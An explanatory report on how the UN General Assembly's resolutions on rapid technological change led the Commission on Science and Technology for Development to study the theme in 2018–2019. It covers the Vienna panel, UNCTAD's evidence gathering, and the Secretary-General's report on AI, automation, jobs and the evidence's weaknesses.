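# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development and its 2018–2019 priority theme on rapid technological change

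## Why did the General Assembly ask the Commission to study rapid technological change?

The United Nations Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is an intergovernmental body that advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. At each annual session, it chooses priority themes for study and discussion at the next. One of its themes for 2018–2019 was the impact of rapid technological change on sustainable development. The Commission took up this theme because the UN General Assembly, in resolution 72/242 of 22 December 2017, had asked it to consider how fast-moving technologies affect the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 as part of the 2030 Agenda.

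"Rapid technological change" has no official definition. The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) includes biotechnology, nanotechnology, renewable energy, satellites and drones under the term. In the magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), Mexico's ambassador to the UN listed artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, robotics, automation, advanced materials and quantum computing.

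Mexico had campaigned for about a year for a resolution on rapid technological change, and it wanted a larger discussion than it got. Several governments agreed that the subject mattered but did not want the UN to create anything new to deal with it. As part of the resulting compromise, the General Assembly asked the Commission to study the subject.

### The UN bodies involved

The Commission is a subsidiary body of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which oversees the UN's economic and social work, so the Assembly sends the Commission requests through the Council. The Commission meets in Geneva, where UNCTAD serves as its secretariat and drafts its papers. After a request, the Commission chooses a priority theme, which members and experts examine at an intersessional panel, held between annual sessions (for this theme, in Vienna in January 2019). A report in the Secretary-General's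 name follows. At the annual session, delegates negotiate a draft resolution, which the Council may adopt, and the Assembly can take account of the result when it next debates the subject. The Commission produces advice and negotiated text but has no regulatory role.

A newer arrangement, the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, covers much of the same ground. UN members set it up in 2015 to support the SDGs with technology. According to the United Nations magazine, it has three parts: an inter-agency task team, which works with ten representatives of civil society, business and science; an online platform for sharing knowledge; and a yearly forum on science, technology and innovation, the STI Forum. Companies, researchers and campaigners meet with governments at the forum in New York. When Mexico brought its proposal to the Assembly, the forum had met only twice, in June 2016 and May 2017.

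The UN already had two forums for discussing technology and development, one in Geneva and one in New York, both reporting to the same Council. Most of the argument over Mexico's initiative was about whether the UN needed a third.

### Mexico's campaign

The campaign's first large event was a meeting of experts at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in Mexico City on 6–8 December 2016. Mexico organised it with two UN bodies, the regional commission for Latin America and the Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA). The meeting's report, DESA's *Expert Group Meeting on Exponential Technological Change, Automation, and Their Policy Implications*, records 49 participants from ten countries.

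The experts disagreed about whether "exponential" was the right word. Some presented evidence that technology, at least in some fields, was improving faster than in the past, and argued that advances in one field were driving advances in others. Others presented evidence that the rate was much the same as before. They argued that a technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it saturates, and that change seems faster when more technologies are on the steep part at once. Some experts placed many current technologies on the steep part, while others placed many near the top, where growth slows. Another group was less concerned with pace than with new technology's tendency to save labour and so reduce demand for low-skilled workers.

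Participants agreed more widely that the present wave differed in scope. Most thought that AI could compete with people at cognitive tasks, and that automation now reached professional and white-collar jobs as well as factory work. Some expected broad improvements in people's lives, while others expected lost jobs and wider inequality within and between countries, with developing countries poorly placed to absorb the new technologies. There was also the opposite complaint, that too little technology was spreading, and too slowly.

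The participants did all want better evidence and a regular place to discuss it. They said the effects of technological change on sustainable development were as "challenging and complex" as those of environmental change, and they wanted automation to become a standing item at the STI Forum. They also suggested a "group of friends" open to any interested UN member, an in-depth UN assessment of how technology could affect the SDGs, and eventually a yearly discussion modelled on the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN gathering of governments, companies and civil society. UN DESA reported that they also asked for early-warning systems and technology foresight, which means systematically trying to identify which emerging technologies will matter most.

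In 2017, Mexico acted on the suggestion to form a group by launching what it called the core group on exponential technological change. The group had 25 member countries by December 2017 and 34 a year later.

Mexico mainly urged other governments to act early. In *Rapid Technological Change, Artificial Intelligence, Automation and their policy implications*, a concept note for a 2018 side event, its Permanent Mission to the United Nations argued that technological change could have broader global effects than climate change, and that governments should prevent the harms now instead of trying to mitigate them later. The mission expected the same technologies to speed up work on the SDGs and to concentrate knowledge and wealth. It argued that the UN, as the centre of international cooperation, had a special responsibility to hold the discussion.

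The numbers behind this case were weaker than the argument. The ambassador's article relied on World Bank estimates that two thirds of jobs in developing countries could technically be automated in the coming decades. National figures ranged from 55 per cent in Uzbekistan to 85 per cent in Ethiopia, and the average was 57 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The article added that low wages and slow adoption could soften the effect in poorer countries. The concept note put the share of jobs that AI had already automated at 58 per cent, which cannot have been true in 2018. That figure is so close to the OECD average that it suggests someone had presented an estimate of jobs that could be automated as a count of jobs that already had been.

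### How the title became narrower

Mexico got the subject onto the Assembly's agenda in 2017 as item 177, on the impact of exponential technological change on sustainable development and peace. The UN library gives this wording in its entry for the addendum to the draft resolution, UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change on the achievement of the Sustainable Development*. The resolution itself changes "exponential" to "rapid", drops peace from the subject, and refers to the achievement of the SDGs, an agreed list of goals, instead of sustainable development in general.

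No delegation explained the change when the Assembly met to adopt the text, but some reasons seem likely. The experts in Mexico City had disputed the word "exponential", and delegations could accept "rapid" without agreeing on a theory of growth rates. Leaving out peace kept the text clear of security questions and within the remit of the UN's development bodies, where the European Union, Japan and the United States all wanted the discussion to stay. The EU's delegate also thanked Mexico for being willing to keep the question from becoming politicised.

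According to the official record, UN General Assembly's *75e séance plénière* (2017), Mexico's ambassador, Juan José Gómez Camacho, described the pace of technological change as extremely rapid or even exponential. He said the issue extended to human rights and other matters that could endanger the peace of societies.

### What resolution 72/242 asked for

The resolution gives its reasons in nine preambular paragraphs and its instructions in five operative ones. The UN Information Centre in Tokyo publishes a full Japanese translation, UN General Assembly's *持続可能な開発目標の達成に関する急速な科学技術の変化の影響* (2018).

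According to the first paragraph of the preamble, the impacts, opportunities and challenges of rapid technological change "are not fully understood", in the English wording reproduced in Digital Watch's *Impact of rapid technological change on the achievement of the sustainable development* (2017). The next three paragraphs refer to the creation of the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, earlier resolutions on science and technology, the first two STI Forums, and a joint meeting on the subject held by ECOSOC and one of the Assembly's committees in October 2017. The fifth concerns the need to understand the effects of the latest developments, with cooperation among governments, companies, researchers and civil society and with respect for each country's policies and priorities.

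The sixth paragraph lists what technology can do for development: reduce poverty and hunger, improve farming, widen access to energy, fight disease, improve education, and raise productivity. The seventh expresses concern about the gaps in science and technology between and within developed and developing countries. The remedies it mentions include better access to science and technology for developing countries, work on the digital divide, and the empowerment of women and girls.

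In the eighth paragraph, the Assembly called innovation a strong driver of growth, acknowledged that new technologies, especially advances in automation, could both transform and disrupt labour markets and the future of work, and spoke of preparing societies and economies for these effects. The Assembly did not estimate how many jobs were at stake or take a side in the dispute among experts, and the resolution does not mention AI by name.

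The Assembly recognised the Commission's central role in the ninth paragraph of the resolution. The wording closely follows a UN General Assembly committee report of the same session, which describes the Commission as "the United Nations focal point for science, technology and innovation for development". This is the closest the resolution comes to giving a reason for choosing the Commission, namely that its job was already to analyse how science and technology can serve the 2030 Agenda.

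The first of the five instructions encourages governments to keep considering how key technological changes affect the SDGs, with a view to national strategies, public policies and stronger skills and institutions. The second is the request to the Commission. The Secretary-General's later report to the Commission, *The impact of rapid technological change on sustainable development* (2019), gives the English wording: the Commission was "to give due consideration to the impact of key rapid technological changes" on the goals. The Assembly made the same request of the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, and told both to work within their existing mandates and resources.

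Paragraph 3 required the mechanism to present evidence-based findings at the third STI Forum in June 2018, less than six months away. The Commission had no deadline. Paragraph 4 added a session to the forum to discuss the findings, with support for participants from developing countries, and the money had to come from outside the UN's regular budget. Paragraph 5 dealt with further debate in the Assembly, and delegations described that paragraph differently on the day they adopted it.

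### Positions at the adoption

Mexico and 19 other countries, including Brazil, France, Indonesia, Kenya and the United Kingdom, put forward the draft. The UN library's entry for UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change on the achievement of the Sustainable Development* (2017) dates it to 18 December 2017. Another 17 countries had joined by the time the Assembly met four days later and adopted the text without a vote. The Assembly did not reach consensus on a successor, UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change on the achievement of the Sustainable Development* (2025), which passed by 157 votes to 2, with one abstention.

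Gómez Camacho told the Assembly that the UN preferred to react rather than anticipate. He stressed that the draft aimed to start a dialogue and understand the effects of technology, not to limit or regulate it. That reassurance probably helped him win a consensus. It also set the scope of the Commission's study, since the Assembly had asked for findings and had proposed no rules.

The EU's delegate welcomed the text and said that, to avoid overlap, the discussion should continue in the mechanism, its forum and the Commission. According to the General Assembly record, Japan's delegate, Ms. Iiguni-Kanda, said that paragraph 4 had originally provided for a new group of experts. Delegations had agreed to add a session to the STI Forum instead, so as not to duplicate existing arrangements. She added that the countries concerned, including Japan, accepted the session on condition that extrabudgetary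 funds paid for it.

This was a loss for Mexico, because an expert group could have built up its own analysis from year to year, which is close to what the participants in Mexico City had wanted. A forum session lasts a few hours and depends on papers that others have written. Without the group, the analysis became the job of the mechanism's inter-agency team and the Commission, and so of UNCTAD's staff in Geneva.

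Japan had grounds for its complaint about duplication. As Iiguni-Kanda pointed out, the agenda of the Assembly's economic committee already included two technology items. The Assembly had adopted a general resolution under one of them two days earlier (UN General Assembly, *Science, technology and innovation for development*, 2018). The United States welcomed discussion at the STI Forum and in the Commission, but it wanted the Assembly to handle the subject under existing agenda items, particularly the one used for that resolution. Its delegate, Ms. Christian, joined the consensus but rejected "a separate track within the Assembly", in the words of an English summary (United Nations, *75th Plenary Meeting of General Assembly 72nd Session*).

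Christian also said that her government did not read paragraph 5 as placing the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session. Gómez Camacho had just told the same meeting that the Assembly was deciding to continue examining the subject at that session. Both statements can be true only if the Assembly continued the examination under an existing agenda item. Mexico's ambassador later made a weaker claim, that the paragraph had "opened the possibility" of keeping the topic on the agenda.

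The other American objection concerned technology transfer, the passing of technology and know-how to those who lack it. Christian dissociated the United States from the sixth preambular paragraph to the extent that calls for "access to technology" promoted transfers that were not voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. (In the published translation, the words on developing countries' access to technology are in the seventh paragraph.) The United States would not accept such language as a basis for later negotiations, and it opposed any wording that it thought could undermine intellectual property rights. Many developing countries regard access as the central question, so the resolution left the Commission with a large disagreement.

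### The debate of 2018 and resolution 73/17

The President of ECOSOC chose Mexico, the resolution's author, and Japan, one of its sceptics, to co-chair the third STI Forum. The forum met on 5–6 June 2018 and heard the mechanism's first findings. According to the summary by Mexico's ambassador, these were that countries needed to act proactively and that the UN should help them identify and apply good policies. The findings were thin for an exercise that began from the premise that nobody fully understood the effects of rapid technological change, though the mechanism had only had a few months to work.

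The Assembly discussed the subject again on 18 October 2018, in an informal briefing and then a formal plenary debate. IISD's *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance* (2018) reports a wider range of demands than at the 2017 meeting. The Assembly's president, María Fernanda Espinosa Garcés, said that technologies such as AI required robust regulatory frameworks. Mexico's foreign minister, Luis Videgaray, still wanted to harness technology without limiting or halting innovation, and Switzerland asked for an innovation-friendly approach to regulation. India called for a "serious discussion" of whether certain areas needed international governance. Cuba said that equal access required financial commitments from developed countries, and Georgia warned that developing countries would probably bear the brunt of job losses from robots and AI.

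By then the Secretary-General had adopted an internal strategy on new technologies and appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel planned to report in the first half of 2019, when the Commission was working on its theme.

On 26 November 2018 the Assembly adopted a second Mexican text, resolution 73/17. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change on the achievement of the Sustainable Development*, initially had 34 sponsors, up from 20 the year before, and they now included India. Its title covers the SDGs "and targets", which ties the analysis to the 169 specific targets under the 17 goals. According to the United Nations magazine, the new text also refers specifically to AI and takes note of the Secretary-General's panel and a new Technology Bank in Turkey for the least developed countries.

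The instructions changed more than the preamble did. The Assembly asked both the mechanism and the Commission for updated findings, whereas in 2017 it had asked the Commission only to consider the subject. It also asked the STI Forum and the Commission to coordinate their work. Mexico had set out to create a new discussion but was now promoting coordination among the existing ones, which partly addressed the complaints about duplication.

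Mexico did make progress on the separate track, however. The resolution invites the Assembly's president to hold a high-level debate on rapid technological change during the 2019–2020 session and provides for the topic to be on the following session's agenda. Mexico's ambassador concluded that member states had now accepted a continuing role for the Assembly, which the United States had argued against eleven months earlier.

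Coordination between Geneva and New York had been requested, but two meetings covering rapid technological change were scheduled for the same week. The Commission's session to consider its findings was set for 13–17 May 2019 in Geneva, and the fourth STI Forum was due to meet in New York on 14 and 15 May.

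## How did the Commission gather its evidence?

The Commission began preparing for that session a year earlier, in May 2018, when it held a high-level round table on rapid technological change at its previous annual session and chose the subject as one of two priority themes for the coming year. The other theme was how science and technology can make communities more resilient, including through citizen science, in which volunteers help collect research data. According to UNCTAD's *Report on the intersessional panel meeting* (2019), the Commission also had to follow up the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005, so rapid technological change shared staff and meeting time with the other two subjects.

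UNCTAD's staff had less than ten months to produce a report in the Secretary-General's name. They asked governments and UN bodies for examples, combined the answers with published literature in an issues paper, and took the paper to the panel in Vienna for comment.

### The questionnaire and the replies

UNCTAD sent five questions to all the Commission's members and to the UN's regional economic commissions. It asked which emerging technologies could help to achieve the SDGs in their country or region, and which policies promoted rapid technological change while limiting the harm. It also asked how these policies dealt with inequality, what difficulties had arisen, and what the international community, including the Commission, should do. The last two questions were requests for contacts and documents. UNCTAD invited "success stories" but did not ask for data on jobs, wages or the number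 of people using a technology.

By December, eleven governments and three regional commissions had replied, according to the draft issues paper for the Commission. The governments were those of the United States, Canada, Mexico, Peru, Chile, South Africa, Egypt, Germany, Austria, Latvia and Turkey. The regional commissions were those for Europe, for Asia and the Pacific, and for Western Asia. None of the eleven governments represents one of the least developed countries, even though the study was about leaving no one behind. The paper lists no reply from the regional commissions for Africa or for Latin America.

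ESCWA (2019), the UN's economic commission for Western Asia, made the most specific requests. It reported that most Arab countries already had national strategies for science and technology but had difficulty turning them into programmes with tangible effects. The obstacles it listed included a weak capacity to absorb technology, bureaucracy, brain drain and the ethical problems of AI. It also warned that new technologies could cause widespread unemployment. It asked the international community to draft template policies and regulations for frontier technologies, develop legal frameworks for using and transferring them, and survey and benchmark them in different countries.

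Canada (2019) proposed that the Commission evaluate how effective gender-responsive policies were in this field, including those on affordability, online threats and digital literacy. It suggested basing the measurement on an existing World Wide Web Foundation tool. It also asked for help in training governments to consider gender and human rights, partly because AI could make it easier to abuse women and girls.

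The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2019) was more sceptical, warning that a focus on technologies was too narrow because new business models could matter as much. For example, it considered Uber's key innovation to be the idea of using the spare capacity of private cars, and the matching software to be less important. It also opposed protecting existing jobs or established firms, and argued that governments should equip workers to keep learning. It had no proposals yet for what the Commission should do.

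Some governments' replies strayed from the questions they were asked. Germany (2019) wrote mainly about off-grid renewable energy, much of it in Africa, because the reply drew on the work of its development ministry. When asked what the international community should do about rapid technological change, it recommended reforms to energy regulation and finance, though it also raised the need for a legal framework for people who work through online platforms. South Africa (2019) answered the question about key emerging technologies by describing its research agenda, including more than 198 research chairs and 15 centres of excellence. It answered the question on international action mostly by listing its own programmes for water, sanitation, energy and health.

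These replies are useful as examples, but nobody could add them up or use them to compare countries, because what a government sent depended on which ministry filled in the form and what that ministry wanted to show. Shamika Sirimanne, the head of the Commission's secretariat at UNCTAD, summarised the technologies and applications in the replies as word clouds in her slides for the Commission. With so few replies, the word clouds are weak evidence of which technologies matter most to developing countries.

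### The issues paper

UNCTAD's secretariat finished the draft issues paper on 20 December 2018, less than four weeks before the panel. Susan Cozzens, of the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States, helped draft parts of it. UNCTAD marked the draft as not to be cited and later published a revised version. The published study for the Commission names two UNCTAD staff members, Bob Bell and Katalin Bokor, as its authors.

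UNCTAD must have published the study after the Commission's session of May 2019, because the acknowledgements mention that session. It probably did so late in the year, since the title page has "Geneva, 2019" but the UN sales number belongs to the 2020 series. Delegates in Vienna and Geneva therefore did not have this version.

The quality of the study's evidence varies considerably. On the use of satellite images and machine learning to estimate poverty, UNCTAD cited academic research and warned that such estimates could become less accurate over time. For several uses of AI in farming, it cited only the websites of companies that sell the products. Many of the other examples are pilot projects. In one, small farmers in Mozambique used information from low-cost drones. UNCTAD acknowledged in a footnote that the good results also depended on trained local operators, advice to farmers and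 widespread mobile phones. The results are therefore evidence that the combination worked, but they don't isolate the drones' contribution.

### The Vienna panel

The panel met at the Vienna International Centre on 15–17 January 2019. It included the Commission's members, international organisations, campaigners, academics and companies. A Min Tjoa, the Commission's chair and a computer scientist at the Vienna University of Technology, used his *Introductory remarks* (2019) to ask for concrete proposals that ministers could consider in May.

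UNCTAD's deputy head, Isabelle Durant, suggested a larger role for the Commission. She recalled that President Macron of France had called for a digital equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Durant (2019), in *Opening Remarks*, said that the Commission "should be the 'digital IPCC'". UNCTAD left this suggestion out of its summary of her speech.

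The exercise was small compared with an IPCC assessment, in which large teams of researchers spend years reviewing the published literature and responding to comments on their drafts. CSTD's *Draft Provisional Programme* (2019) schedules one day, 16 January, for rapid technological change. Sirimanne had fifteen minutes to introduce the issues paper, and four experts and their questioners had the rest of the morning. The afternoon had an hour of national cases and two hours of group discussion.

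Yaye Kène Gassama, a Senegalese professor who chaired the African Union's panel on emerging technologies, spoke about Africa. Her panel had identified ten technologies with potential for development and had published reports on three of them. Drones could map land and show farmers where to apply water, fertiliser and pesticide. Microgrids, small local electricity networks, could bring power to communities and would require less capital than a national grid. The third was the gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population because most offspring inherit it. At the time, nobody had released one in the wild. The Secretary-General's report therefore describes gene drives more accurately, as "a potential complementary intervention", than UNCTAD's summary, which calls them "an effective approach" to controlling the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

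Shashi Buluswar, of the Institute for Transformative Technologies in the United States, presented a study of 50 technological breakthroughs that development still needed, in fields from electricity and water to health and human rights. He compared them to the Haber–Bosch process, the industrial method of making ammonia that led to cheap fertiliser and helped make South Asia's green revolution possible. He concluded that solutions on this scale would probably need sophisticated research and would have to be commercially attractive. He therefore advised countries to invest in research capacity over the long term and, in the meantime, to choose priority sectors and form partnerships with companies. This is harder than adopting existing drones or microgrids, especially for poorer countries.

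Cecilia Ugaz Estrada, of the UN Industrial Development Organization, spoke about manufacturing. She divided digital production into four generations, beginning with isolated tools such as computer-aided design. The second and third connect more and more of a company's activities, and the fourth is the "smart factory". Older generations remain in use beside newer ones. In *The Impact of rapid technological change on sustainable development*, she asked whether a country must learn each generation in turn or can skip ahead. She left the question open, and argued that an industrial strategy should fit the capabilities a country already has. Her last slide listed topics for research, including what helps or hinders the spread of advanced technologies in developing countries, and how these technologies affect employment, skills and gender. The General Assembly had wanted to understand much the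 same things.

Kriti Sharma, who led work on AI at the British software company Sage, gave the talk that dealt most directly with AI. She said that some systems were biased, and that facial recognition made more errors with people who were poorly represented in the training data. She presented an AI companion that advised adolescents on sexual and reproductive health. Its designers had treated ethics as a feature from the start. She wanted companies to build AI that augments human intelligence instead of replacing it, and to coordinate their ethical standards. UNCTAD's summary describes the designers' intentions but includes no results from the companion, so readers cannot judge from it whether the advice was good.

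Three governments then presented their cases. Egypt described a pilot telemedicine programme that it had expanded nationwide. Latvia wanted to become a "data-driven nation" and listed machine translation, 5G mobile networks, online platforms for political participation and the use of AI to tailor treatment for advanced melanoma. Saudi Arabia had a strategy for applying five technologies (AI, robotics, blockchain, virtual reality and augmented reality) in five industries, including energy and health care. UNCTAD described these activities and plans but gave no figures on patients, costs or jobs.

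### What "rapid technological change" meant

The participants also discussed what the theme's title meant. They asked how the present period differed from earlier technological eras, and how the phrase related to "exponential technologies", "frontier technologies" and "industry 4.0". UNCTAD recorded no agreed answer. Ugaz Estrada's slides had illustrated the problem by listing the technologies under four popular labels, with a lot of overlap between the lists.

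It was also unclear whether technological change was rapid. UNECE wrote in its reply that "there is not at all a consensus that technological change is rapid today" and referred UNCTAD to the economist Robert Gordon, who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that innovation is likely to be slow for decades. Experts in Mexico City had disagreed about the same point in 2016. UNCTAD nevertheless opened its study by stating that recent decades had seen "a dramatically accelerating pace" in the development and adoption of new technologies.

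The Secretary-General's report avoids the dispute by listing technologies and expressly leaving the phrase undefined. This was practical, since governments can discuss drones or AI without a theory of how fast technology advances. But readers cannot use a list to test whether change is speeding up, or to separate the effects of its speed from the effects of the technologies themselves.

### The three discussion groups

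In the afternoon the participants split into three groups, each chaired by an expert speaker. The group on leaving no one behind was the most doubtful about technology projects. Its members said that such projects could fail to last where local skills were weak or habits slow to change, and that some solved one problem but created another. They also said that many were designed for efficiency, with too little thought for excluded communities. The group recommended that communities identify their own problems, and it wanted to balance intellectual property rights against access for the poor. The United States had dissociated itself from part of resolution 72/242 over a closely related subject.

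The group on national policies found that no single set of policies would suit every country. It recommended that governments compare how they design their strategies and which ministry leads, and that they use technology foresight to judge how new technologies might affect their main industries, social inclusion and the environment. The countries that most need such exercises may be the least able to carry them out. One delegate had pointed out during the morning's discussion that many countries lacked the capacity to assess a technology's likely effects.

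The group on international cooperation agreed that the UN's work on science and technology was fragmented. It called for better coordination, "starting with logistical and scheduling concerns", but that May the Commission and the STI Forum met in the same week. The group also noted that few people in the UN system knew about the Commission's work, although Sirimanne had opened the meeting the day before by describing the Commission as the UN's leading platform for discussing science policy. The group praised the Commission's national policy reviews and its attention to gender, though people who attend a Commission meeting are likely to think well of it.

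The panel's suggestions were more general than some of the written requests. Its most ambitious suggestion was that the international community work towards an international mechanism for technology assessment and foresight, which would help developing countries judge the immediate and long-term effects of new technologies. The panel also proposed a global discussion of the ethical questions and encouraged the Commission to support collaboration, improve coordination, and share lessons and examples of good practice. The suggestions did not include Canada's proposal to examine whether policies worked or ESCWA's request for surveys and benchmarking. Without that kind of work, the Commission would have to rely on governments to tell it which practices were good.

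### From the panel to the Secretary-General's report

The Secretary-General's report followed on 4 March, less than seven weeks after the panel. It draws on the issues paper, the panel's findings, the members' cases and published literature. UNCTAD did not issue its account of the Vienna discussions until 20 March.

Much of the evidence in the Secretary-General's report to the Commission depended on what members chose to send, as its footnotes show. The report cites the Egyptian government on Egypt's telemedicine programme and the Latvian government on Latvia's melanoma treatment. It describes Turkey's road map for smart manufacturing as having "proved to be an effective way" to support industrial change, citing Turkey itself. These governments may well be right, but UNCTAD cited no outside evaluation in any of the three cases.

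The report's claim that India's Aadhaar system "enabled the financial inclusion of 1.2 billion people" also looks wrong. Its footnote cites the contribution from the regional commission for Asia and the Pacific. In Vienna, Durant had said that Aadhaar, a digital identity programme, had enrolled over 94 per cent of India's population, which would be roughly the same number of people. The figure therefore seems to count people with an identity number, who may not have a bank account or use one.

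The method was a cheap way to find out what governments were trying, where they saw obstacles and what help they wanted. Cost mattered because the Assembly had told the Commission to work within existing resources. But the method could not establish how many jobs automation would remove or whether a policy had reduced inequality, because UNCTAD made no new measurements and had no common data from its members.

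Another part of the UN, the Technology Facilitation Mechanism's inter-agency team, was collecting evidence on the same subject at the same time. Its open call for empirical evidence from scientists, engineers, economists and policy analysts ran from 14 December 2018 to 31 January 2019. COMECSO, the Mexican social science council, reproduced the call in *Rapid Technological Change* (2018). UNCTAD's questionnaire, by contrast, had gone to governments and UN bodies. The two approaches could have complemented each other, but running them separately was an example of the fragmentation that the Vienna group complained about.

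In March the Commission's secretariat sent a summary of the Vienna panel's findings to the High-level Political Forum, the UN's main yearly meeting on the SDGs, ahead of its July session. In CSTD's *Contribution to the High-level Political Forum* (2019), the secretariat invited the forum to consider the panel's findings and recommendations, and noted that the Commission would not consider them until May.

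## What did the Secretary-General's report say about AI, automation and development?

UNCTAD drafted the Secretary-General's 17-page report (E/CN.16/2019/2) for delegates to read before the May session. Its main argument is that new technologies can speed up progress on the SDGs, but only in countries with the skills, institutions and infrastructure to absorb them. AI appears first as a tool for farming, energy and medicine, and later as a source of lost jobs, bias and decisions that nobody can explain.

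### Five routes to the goals

UNCTAD described five ways technology could help. It can raise real incomes by making workers more productive and goods cheaper. It can spread solutions to problems that hold back development. It can also let more people take part in social and economic life, replace polluting production methods with cleaner ones, and give governments better planning tools.

One such planning tool is a poverty estimate made from phone records or satellite images. Governments usually measure poverty with household surveys, which are slow and expensive, and many poor countries run few of them. Using the places a survey did cover, researchers can train a machine-learning model to find patterns in phone or satellite data that match the survey's measure of wealth. The patterns might be in how often people call and how much airtime they buy, or in the roofs, roads and fields shown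 in satellite images. The model can then estimate poverty in places that no survey team has visited. UNCTAD cited the UN's data unit, Global Pulse, on phone records and a 2016 paper in *Science* by Neal Jean and colleagues on satellite images. It accepted that both methods had worked in trials.

The model relies on a correlation from the time of the survey, which may no longer hold. If people switch from phone calls to messaging apps, a family may buy less airtime without having become poorer, but the model will still count it as poorer. UNCTAD cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and eventually overestimated them badly. UNCTAD therefore wanted countries to have people who could tell when an estimate was misleading. The most direct check is a new survey, so the technique can fill the gaps between surveys but cannot replace them.

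The main example for social inclusion was Aadhaar. The doubtful claim about the financial inclusion of 1.2 billion people came from ESCAP (2019), the UN regional commission for Asia and the Pacific. ESCAP's *The 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development and the future of technology* (2018) makes the same claim, citing a speech that India gave to the Commission. The Delegation of India's *Statement by India* (2017) reported that the government had given identity numbers to more than 1.12 billion people, helped to open nearly 300 million bank accounts and paid benefits directly to 338.6 million people, but it did not claim that 1.2 billion people had gained access to finance.

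That was impossible, because India did not have 1.2 billion adults. The World Bank found in 2017 that 190 million Indian adults had no account. CGAP's *India Moves Toward Universal Financial Inclusion*, which uses the same survey, puts the share of adults with an account at 80 per cent, up from 53 per cent in 2014. Together, these figures imply that India had about 950 million adults, of whom about 760 million had an account. The 1.2 billion figure does appear in *The Global Findex Database 2017*, but as the number of adults worldwide who opened an account between 2011 and 2017. India's progress was still remarkable, since CGAP counted 300 million new accounts in a few years, although The Hans India (2018) reported that almost half of account owners had an account they had not used in the past year. UNCTAD could have caught the error by checking the Commission's own records.

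Aadhaar illustrates the report's point about absorption. ESCAP explained that India linked the identity number to a mobile phone, a low-cost account and a payment system that public and private banks could share. UNCTAD argued that technology in general depends on such links, and that neither old nor new technologies were likely to deliver much without suitable policies. It advised governments to strengthen their national innovation systems, which consist of the abilities of firms, universities, public bodies and users, the connections among them, and the conditions in which they work. In poorer countries, this starts with learning to adopt and adapt existing technology.

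In its published study, UNCTAD cited mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa as a warning. People bought phones, but institutions did not develop alongside the technology, and the region missed chances to use it to build industries and innovate. The argument is plausible but hard to test. UNCTAD did not specify how strong an innovation system has to be, so when a technology fails, one can always conclude that the system was too weak.

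### Automation and jobs

UNCTAD expected new technologies to create jobs overall and in the long term, but to badly disrupt particular industries. It said the effect in each country would depend on its level of industrialisation and development, skills, labour costs, products and exports, technological capacity, infrastructure, demography, and policies that encourage or discourage automation.

The list does not rank these factors, but the published study discusses labour costs most. A factory has little reason to buy a robot, even one that works well, if workers can do the same job for less. UNCTAD estimated that the world had fewer than two million industrial robots, mostly in the car, electrical and electronics industries of a few countries. Low-wage work such as sewing clothes had hardly changed.

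As an example of a policy that discourages automation, the report says that South Korea was the first country in the world to develop a tax on robots. This is incorrect, because South Korea had reduced a subsidy. According to Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, the government had announced a smaller tax deduction for companies that invested in automation equipment. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports that the credit fell from 3 to 1 per cent for large companies and from 5 to 3 per cent for mid-sized ones, but stayed at 7 per cent for small firms. ESCAP had been more careful in 2018, writing of "what has been coined the world's first robot tax" and citing a newspaper. UNCTAD dropped that qualification and cited ESCAP's contribution to the Vienna panel, which does not mention a robot tax.

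Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, used the cut in the tax credit, which took effect in 2018, as a natural experiment. Investment in automation fell sharply in industries where the cut affected many firms, and the affected firms employed more people, which suggests that robots had been replacing workers. Firms short of finance invested less overall. The others hired more workers and moved money to more productive uses, so the old credit had probably encouraged some companies to buy robots that were not worth the cost.

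Estimates of how many jobs automation would remove varied widely. For Japan alone, ESCAP found studies with estimates between 7 and 55 per cent. Some of the best-known estimates also measured different things. The World Economic Forum predicted that 15 large economies would lose over five million jobs by 2020, after counting new jobs. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that machines could technically do 785 million jobs in Asia and the Pacific, whether or not employers would find it worthwhile to use them. UNCTAD attributed the variation to different assumptions and methods, and complained that most studies counted lost jobs and ignored new ones. It offered no estimate of its own in the Secretary-General's report.

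The most reassuring evidence the published study cites is the economist James Bessen's finding that, by 2010, automation had eliminated only one of the 260 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator. But an occupation can survive with a fraction of its former workers, so the finding is little help in predicting how many people will have jobs.

UNCTAD's moderate view of automation also rested on its 2019 judgement that machines were, at least for the moment, "not perfect or even good substitutes for many tasks". Citing a 2016 World Bank report, it added that full automation takes time even in rich countries. AI systems can now write, program and analyse documents, so its judgement of the technology is out of date.

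The effects on employment are less clear. South Korea is a good place to look for them because it had more robots per factory worker than any other country in 2016. *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, reports an OECD analysis that found no clear evidence that AI had reduced overall employment there. The OECD did find pressure, mainly on younger workers and certain routine jobs. Construction lost roughly 125,000 to 140,000 jobs in 2025, but ITIF blames a sharp fall in building investment. It also warns that gaps in the statistics make it difficult to measure layoffs due to technology as they happen. So far this fits UNCTAD's expectation of damage to particular groups, but South Korea is rich, and its experience may not apply to the poorer countries that the Commission was most concerned about.

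UNCTAD thought that automation could widen the gap between women and men at work. It argued that women hold many of the jobs at high risk and few of the science and engineering jobs for which demand should grow. The safer jobs that women hold also tend to pay less than those that men hold. However, according to the published study, women predominate in day care and social work, which robots are unlikely to take over. UNCTAD still considered it premature to say that men would become the disadvantaged group.

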